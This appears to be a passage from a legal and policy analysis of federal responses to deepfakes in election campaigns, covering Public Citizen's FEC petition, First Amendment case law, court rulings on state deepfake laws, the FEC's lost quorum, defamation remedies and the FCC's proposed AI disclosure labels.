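In his argument about tailoring, Cooksey cited disclosure as the alternative, based on the Supreme Court's decision in Citizens United v. FEC (2010). But the petition already allowed any deepfake that carried a clear notice, and he did not explain why that exemption was not enough. He also said his objection would hold even for a rule "tightly framed within the terms of § 30124(a)". But § 30124(a) itself restricts campaign speech by its content, and he did not suggest that it was unconstitutional.

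Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy argued that a rule against fraud would serve First Amendment values. The First Amendment has never protected fraud, so a rule limited to fraud would not have to survive strict scrutiny. But deceiving voters may not be fraud in the constitutional sense.

The main precedent is United States v. Alvarez (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military honours. No single opinion had a majority, but six justices agreed that the government may not punish this lie merely because it is false. They left room for laws against lies that cause specific kinds of harm, including fraud, defamation and the impersonation of officials. The Court did not decide whether a vote changed by a deepfake counts as that kind of harm.

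In *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839, one of the laws Newsom had signed. California had compared the law to a ban on fraud. Mendez answered that intent to manipulate voters was not enough, because fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie or suffered an actual injury, and AB 2839 required neither. Public Citizen's proposal would have the same problem, because the definition of fraud it borrowed from the Novacek case covers lies "reasonably calculated to deceive", whether or not they deceive anyone.

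The petition's supporters have a better argument about impersonation. On the narrow reading, part (a) bans posing as another campaign, which is close to posing as an official. A rule limited to such impersonation would be the easiest to defend under the First Amendment and the one the FEC most clearly had the power to write.

### What courts have done with state laws

Federal courts have considered challenges to election-deepfake laws in California, Hawaii and Minnesota. All three laws cover many more people than the proposed FEC rule.

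| Rule | Who it covers | State of mind | Effect on the candidate or election | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen's proposal | Federal candidates and their agents | Deliberate deception | "Damaging" to the opponent | FEC declined to adopt it, September 2024 |
| California AB 2839 | Anyone, with looser rules for some speakers | Malice and knowledge | Reasonably likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in the result | Struck down, August 2025 |
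| Hawaii Act 191 | Any person | Recklessness | Risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote | Struck down, January 2026 |
| Minnesota § 609.771 | Anyone | Knowledge or recklessness, with intent to influence an election | None required | Appeals court declined to block it, February 2026 |

Mendez cited the Biden robocall and found that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, so the law passed the first half of strict scrutiny. It failed the second half because California had less restrictive options. The state could have limited the law to lies about when and where to vote, for example, or let only candidates who were harmed sue. It could also have relied on defamation law and fact-checking.

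Some of Mendez's objections to AB 2839 would not apply to the FEC proposal. AB 2839 let anyone who received a deceptive clip sue for damages, even if the defendant had only reposted it. It also required a label on parody. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025) reports that Mendez thought the label would "kill the joke". Public Citizen would have allowed unlabeled parody if it deceived nobody.

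Other parts of the ruling would also weigh against the proposal. Supporters of the petition stressed that it covered only deliberate deception, but California's law already required malice and knowing distribution, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (2024), and the court still ruled against it. Mendez also objected that the law punished deepfakes that harmed a candidate but not those that helped, which he called viewpoint discrimination. The word "damaging" in part (a) makes the same distinction.

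He also held that the law was unconstitutionally vague. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's summary, he reasoned that California could not say whether Kohls's video broke the law and that the boundaries of electoral harm were unclear. The Institute for Free Speech had made a very similar argument to the FEC, but his ruling is one trial judge's view of a much broader law.

Mendez struck down Newsom's other law, AB 2655, on different grounds. It would have required social media platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) rests on Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what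 users post, so the ruling has little bearing on a rule for candidates. California appealed in September 2025, and the challengers filed their answer on AB 2655 in March 2026.

Hawaii's law was the furthest from the FEC proposal. It banned recklessly distributing deceptive media with a risk of "changing the voting behavior of voters", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Every campaign ad aims to change how people vote. Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for the Babylon Bee, a satire site, on January 30, 2026. She found that the law discriminated "based on content and speaker" (The Washington Times, 2026) and that it was vague and would chill speech, according to the blog Legal Insurrection. Clay Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed her permanent injunction as a victory for satire over an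 "overly broad" law.

No court has yet decided whether Minnesota's law is constitutional. The law, passed in 2023, makes it a crime to share realistic deepfakes of people without their consent in order to influence an election. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, asked the courts to block it. A federal appeals court refused in February 2026 because Franson had waited too long and Kohls lacked standing to sue (Moreno, 2026, *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes*). The trial judge had found that the law did not cover Kohls's videos because he labelled them as parody. X Corp., which owns the platform X, has also sued. A judge denied it an early ruling in December 2025 because the company had not shown that the law could harm it (Weld, 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*).

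The FEC could learn more from a decision on the merits in Minnesota than from the California and Hawaii rulings. Minnesota's law requires intent to influence the election but does not require damage to the candidate, so a court would have to consider a ban on deceptive deepfakes without the reference to damage that so concerned the petition's critics.

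## Alternatives to a new FEC rule: case-by-case enforcement, defamation suits and AI labels

Cooksey also argued that a new rule was unnecessary because the FEC could apply existing law to deepfakes case by case, defamation was a matter for state courts, and technology companies were already acting voluntarily. The 2026 campaign was the first real test of these arguments. Cooksey was answering the petition, but his arguments also bear on Weintraub's view that the commission should have clarified the law through a rulemaking.

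### Whether AI ads were too rare to regulate

In September 2024, Cooksey wrote that campaigns had made "relatively minimal use" of AI and that worries about it were mostly theoretical. The FEC had not yet considered any enforcement case or advisory opinion involving AI, so he saw little evidence to base a rule on.

He was right about 2024, when campaigns spent less than $63,000 promoting AI-generated ads. That figure is derived from Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, which reported that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times what campaigns had spent in the 2024 cycle. The Washington Sun's figure of over $180 million is probably the same number, rounded.

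Much of the 2026 spending on AI ads came late. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 ads by September 4. Six weeks later, the project's count had reached 220 ads and at least $137 million, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

These totals don't measure deception, because the project includes any ad generated or enhanced with AI. They also don't show how many of the ads came from candidates and their agents, the only people a rule under part (a) could have covered. But nobody could now reject a rule on the ground that campaigns hardly use AI. The FEC had not ruled out a later rulemaking, since its official notice declined to start one only "at this time".

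The partisan split in AI ads would make a second attempt at a rule harder. In 2024, Lindenbaum and Broussard wrote that AI attacks "routinely cross the aisle" and hoped this would keep regulation bipartisan. Deck later reported that Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the AI ads in the midterms. If one party makes nearly all the ads, its commissioners have a reason to see a new rule as aimed at their side.

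Cooksey's faith in voluntary action has proved less justified. He cited the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry project that tags a file with a record of how it was made. But he also quoted Adobe, one of its members, as saying that such records give "the good actors" a way to be believed. A campaign that wants to fool voters can leave the record off. The American Association of Political Consultants condemned deceptive AI content in May 2023, but the Congressional Research Service described this as a voluntary professional standard.

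More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice of AI use, according to a report covered by Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. This figure shows that voluntary labelling had not become normal, but not that most AI ads were fraudulent, since an ad can lack a notice without deceiving anyone. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, partly blamed the lack of labels on the patchwork of state laws.

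Cooksey's remaining practical objection was that the FEC had no technical expertise in AI. Such expertise matters a good deal for a rule that defines AI content in general, but less for the petition's typical case, because a candidate usually knows whether he said something, and investigators can ask the rival campaign how it made the clip. But the agency's capacity has shrunk since then. Its financial report estimated that it had lost about 229 years of institutional knowledge through departures in the 2026 fiscal year.

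### What the interpretive rule settled

Instead of a rulemaking, the commission issued a three-page interpretive rule in which it called § 30124 "technology neutral". The section's ban on fraud therefore applies whether someone commits the fraud with AI, a forged signature, a doctored document or anything else.

Hardly anyone had disputed this. The dispute was over deepfakes that name their sponsor, and the commission did not address those directly.

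The document's wording leans towards the critics. In it, the commission described § 30124 as a ban on misrepresenting "campaign authority" and wrote that the legal question is whether someone "fraudulently holds himself or herself out" as acting for another candidate or party. A campaign lawyer could reasonably read that as permission for a deepfake that clearly names its sponsor, but could not rely on that reading, because the commission also wrote that the document binds neither the commission nor the public.

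Lindenbaum and Broussard nevertheless said the guidance provided "the sought-after clarity" before the 2024 election. Weintraub disagreed in a separate statement on the day of the vote. According to The Regulatory Review, she was alarmed by the spread of deepfakes in politics and believed the FEC could have had a rule in place before November if it had moved faster.

Weintraub's complaint about the interpretive rule's content is fair, because it does not answer the questions she wanted a rule to settle, such as what effect a disclaimer has. Her timetable is more doubtful. The comment period on the petition closed in October 2023, which left about a year to draft a proposal, take comments on it, find four votes and send the result to Congress for review. The FEC could have done that, but it has rarely worked so quickly. In December 2023, for example, it adopted final rules in a project it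 had opened in 2013 to modernise its regulations for new technology.

Existing law led to a fine in one prominent case, but the FCC imposed it, not the FEC. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the federal law on automated calls. That September it fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire, $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from. The FCC could do this without a law about deepfakes because Kramer used phone calls, but most deepfakes reach voters as video.

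### Case-by-case enforcement without enough commissioners

Case-by-case enforcement can clarify a law if the agency has enough members to decide cases. The FEC needs four to issue advisory opinions or approve enforcement, and it has not had four since the end of April 2025. By then Trump had removed Weintraub, and Cooksey and Dickerson had resigned. Trainor left that autumn to run for Congress, so only Broussard and Lindenbaum remained.

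The commission had never gone so long without a quorum. After 19 months, it had more than 300 enforcement matters waiting for a decision, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). It appears not to have decided any deepfake complaint in the seven months between the interpretive rule and the loss of its quorum, and it could not decide any afterwards. The backlog may include such complaints, which the FEC keeps confidential until it closes them.

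The loss of advisory opinions matters as much. A campaign unsure about a planned ad can normally ask the commission in advance and get an answer within 60 days, or sooner just before an election. This procedure is the critics' best reply to the charge that, under case-by-case enforcement, people learn what the law means only after they have broken it. It was unavailable throughout the 2026 general election campaign. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reports that in July Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, asked the FEC for help with AI. The two remaining commissioners could not have adopted anything in response.

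The critics could not have known in September 2024 that this would happen. It would have hindered enforcement of a rule too, since it takes four commissioners to penalise anyone, as Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* (2026) pointed out. But a rule adopted in 2024 would still have been law in 2026. Campaigns would have known what it forbade, whereas case-by-case enforcement left them with no decisions to consult. A later commission could have punished violations within five years, and the Justice Department can also prosecute knowing and willful violations of § 30124 without the FEC.

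The commission may soon regain its quorum. Greenwood (2026) reported in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that a Senate committee approved two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on a party-line vote on December 1, 2026. The full Senate was due to vote on them on December 7. If both join, the commission will have two Republicans and two Democrats, and every enforcement decision will need all four votes. The commissioners would be unlikely to agree in a case about a deepfake with a named sponsor, given how the parties have divided over part (a).

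Even a full commission might do little about the ads that worried Public Citizen. Cooksey wrote that ads that "distort or even fabricate" an opponent's words or actions are generally lawful if they carry a proper disclaimer naming the source. On that reading, the FEC would dismiss cases over such ads one at a time.

### Defamation suits

Defamation law covers more speakers than the petition did, because candidates can sue anyone who defames them, including super PACs.

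A candidate who sues for defamation must meet a demanding standard. New York Times v. Sullivan (1964) requires a public official to prove "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to ill will. The Supreme Court applied the same test to candidates in Monitor Patriot Co. v. Roy (1971), which Cooksey cited for the principle that free speech matters most in election campaigns.

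The actual malice standard protects most political attacks from defamation suits, because the speaker can usually claim to have believed them. It is much less of an obstacle with deepfakes, because a campaign that fabricates a recording of its opponent knows the recording is false. Someone who only reposts the clip may not know this and would be harder to sue.

The candidate must also show that the clip conveyed something false and damaging to his reputation, and many deepfakes would fail this test. In Masson v. New Yorker Magazine (1991), the Supreme Court held that changing a person's words is not enough to prove actual malice unless it materially changes their meaning. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee posted an AI-generated video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, speaking a line about the government shutdown that he had really said to a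 news outlet. Schumer would have had great difficulty suing over the fake footage because the quotation was accurate. The images of Trump embracing Fauci are a closer case because they were false, but a court might well doubt that showing the two men hugging was defamatory.

A bigger weakness of defamation suits is that they can end years after the election. Alphonse Roy, the candidate in the Monitor Patriot case, sued over a newspaper column that called him a "former small-time bootlegger" three days before a Senate primary in September 1960. He won a verdict, but the Supreme Court overturned it in 1971. Roy Moore sued a Democratic super PAC over an ad from the 2017 Senate race in Alabama, and a jury reached its verdict in August 2022. Courts rarely order a speaker to withdraw a statement before trial, so even a candidate who is certain to win the suit can lose the election because of the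 clip.

The FEC is slow too. It took almost four years to explain its decision on the Matta Tuchman mailing, and even longer to dismiss the case of the joke PAC. Neither a complaint nor a lawsuit would normally remove a deepfake before people vote. A specific rule could add deterrence, because a campaign's lawyers could cite it before the ad ran.

Candidates can act faster by sending a cease-and-desist letter, which threatens a suit unless the recipient stops running an ad. A television station that receives one about a super PAC's ad can drop the ad, and has a reason to, since it could be liable itself. But federal law forbids stations to censor candidates' ads, and the Supreme Court held in 1959 that stations are therefore immune from defamation suits over what candidates say in them. A letter to a station is thus least useful against candidates, the people part (a) covers.

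Defamation law offers a remedy for the worst fabrications, especially those from outside groups. But it compensates the candidate, and the petition was mainly about protecting voters, who cannot sue for being deceived.

### The FCC's plan for AI labels

In May 2024 the FCC's Democratic chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, proposed requiring television and radio stations to announce on air when a political ad contained AI-generated content. The plan did not prohibit such content. It covered ads from both candidates and outside groups, but not ads on social media or streaming services.

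Cooksey wrote to Rosenworcel on June 3 to object. He warned that the plan could create "irreconcilable conflicts" between the two agencies and end up in federal court, according to SHOOTonline's *FCC pursues new rules for AI in political ads*.

Weintraub replied with her own letter three days later. Weintraub (2024) told Rosenworcel that the public would benefit from knowing when political ads use AI, and that both agencies should conduct rulemakings within their own jurisdictions because no single agency could cover the whole subject. She noted that Congress had authorised the FCC in 2002 to regulate certain disclaimers on certain political ads, but deferred to Rosenworcel on the wider question of the FCC's powers under communications law. In September, eight days before the FEC rejected the petition, she testified at a forum on AI and elections with leaders of both agencies.

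Weintraub's letter offered cautious support. The FCC had not yet published its text, and she said she looked forward to reading it. The later objections to the details therefore concerned the FCC's drafting, which she had not seen when she wrote.

The FCC voted in July to propose the rule, over the dissent of Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner. Carr (2024) argued that Congress had given the FEC "exclusive" authority over the Federal Election Campaign Act, including disclosures in political ads on television and radio. The FEC does have that authority over the Act, but the FCC was relying on communications law, which already requires stations to announce who paid for an ad. The 2002 provision that Weintraub cited also gives the FCC a role in political disclaimers. But it concerns candidates identifying themselves and approving their ads, so it does not settle whether the FCC could require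 a notice about AI.

Carr, a Republican on the FCC, said that AI labels were the FEC's business, while Cooksey, a Republican on the FEC, said that the FEC had no power to ban or specially regulate deceptive AI content. If both were right, only Congress could act.

Carr's practical objections were better. He said viewers would see notices "on some screens but not others", and the notices wouldn't indicate which part of an ad AI had produced. Viewers used to labels on television might trust an unlabelled deepfake online. Weintraub answered that the two agencies' rules would complement each other. That was plausible in principle, since the FEC regulates online campaign ads too, but by then her own commission was heading towards rejecting the petition. Carr also expected wealthy partisans to use the rule as a weapon, and complained that it would probably take effect after early voting had begun.

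Three advocacy groups also opposed the plan: the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), the Institute for Free Speech and Americans for Prosperity. Apart from which agency should act, the critics' main concerns were the definition of AI and the label's effect on voters. The FCC proposed to cover images, audio and video that depict people or events and are generated with any "computational technology or other machine-based system". Read literally, that could include an ad whose editor had used software to fill in a background. That ad would carry the same notice as one with an invented confession, and voters might distrust both equally.

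This is a serious flaw in the proposal, but a narrower definition could fix most of it. The FCC could have required labels only on realistic depictions of real people saying or doing things they did not say or do. Public Citizen's petition came close to this, since a campaign needed the notice only if its ad would have been deliberately deceptive without it.

The FCC never voted on a final rule under Rosenworcel, who left in January 2025. Trump chose Carr to succeed her as head of the agency, so the plan had almost no chance of being adopted.

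### Disclosure as the less restrictive alternative

Weintraub and Cooksey both relied on Citizens United v. FEC (2010), in which the Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to spend without limit on independent political ads but upheld disclosure requirements. Weintraub quoted the Court's remark that transparency helps voters "give proper weight to different speakers and messages". Cooksey, arguing against a ban, quoted its description of disclosure as "a less restrictive alternative to more comprehensive regulations of speech".

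Neither quotation quite fits AI labels. The disclosures in Citizens United identified who was paying for an ad, whereas an AI label describes how the ad was made. A speaker could reasonably find that more intrusive, especially if the label implies that the ad is dishonest. Weintraub needed a further argument that knowing a clip is synthetic helps voters in the same way as knowing its sponsor.

Cooksey praised disclosure in September after opposing a disclosure rule in June. These positions are in tension but don't flatly contradict each other, because his letter objected to the FCC imposing the rule, and someone can prefer labels to a ban while thinking that only Congress may require them.

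Critics who think AI labels mislead voters cannot consistently offer labels as the alternative that makes a ban unnecessary. Under strict scrutiny, a less restrictive alternative counts against a law only if it would also achieve the law's purpose. These critics would have to rely on sponsor disclaimers, which do not reveal that a clip is fake, or on a denial by the candidate it depicts. A denial may be enough when a deepfake appears in June, but it is much less likely to reach the same viewers when the clip appears the weekend before the election.
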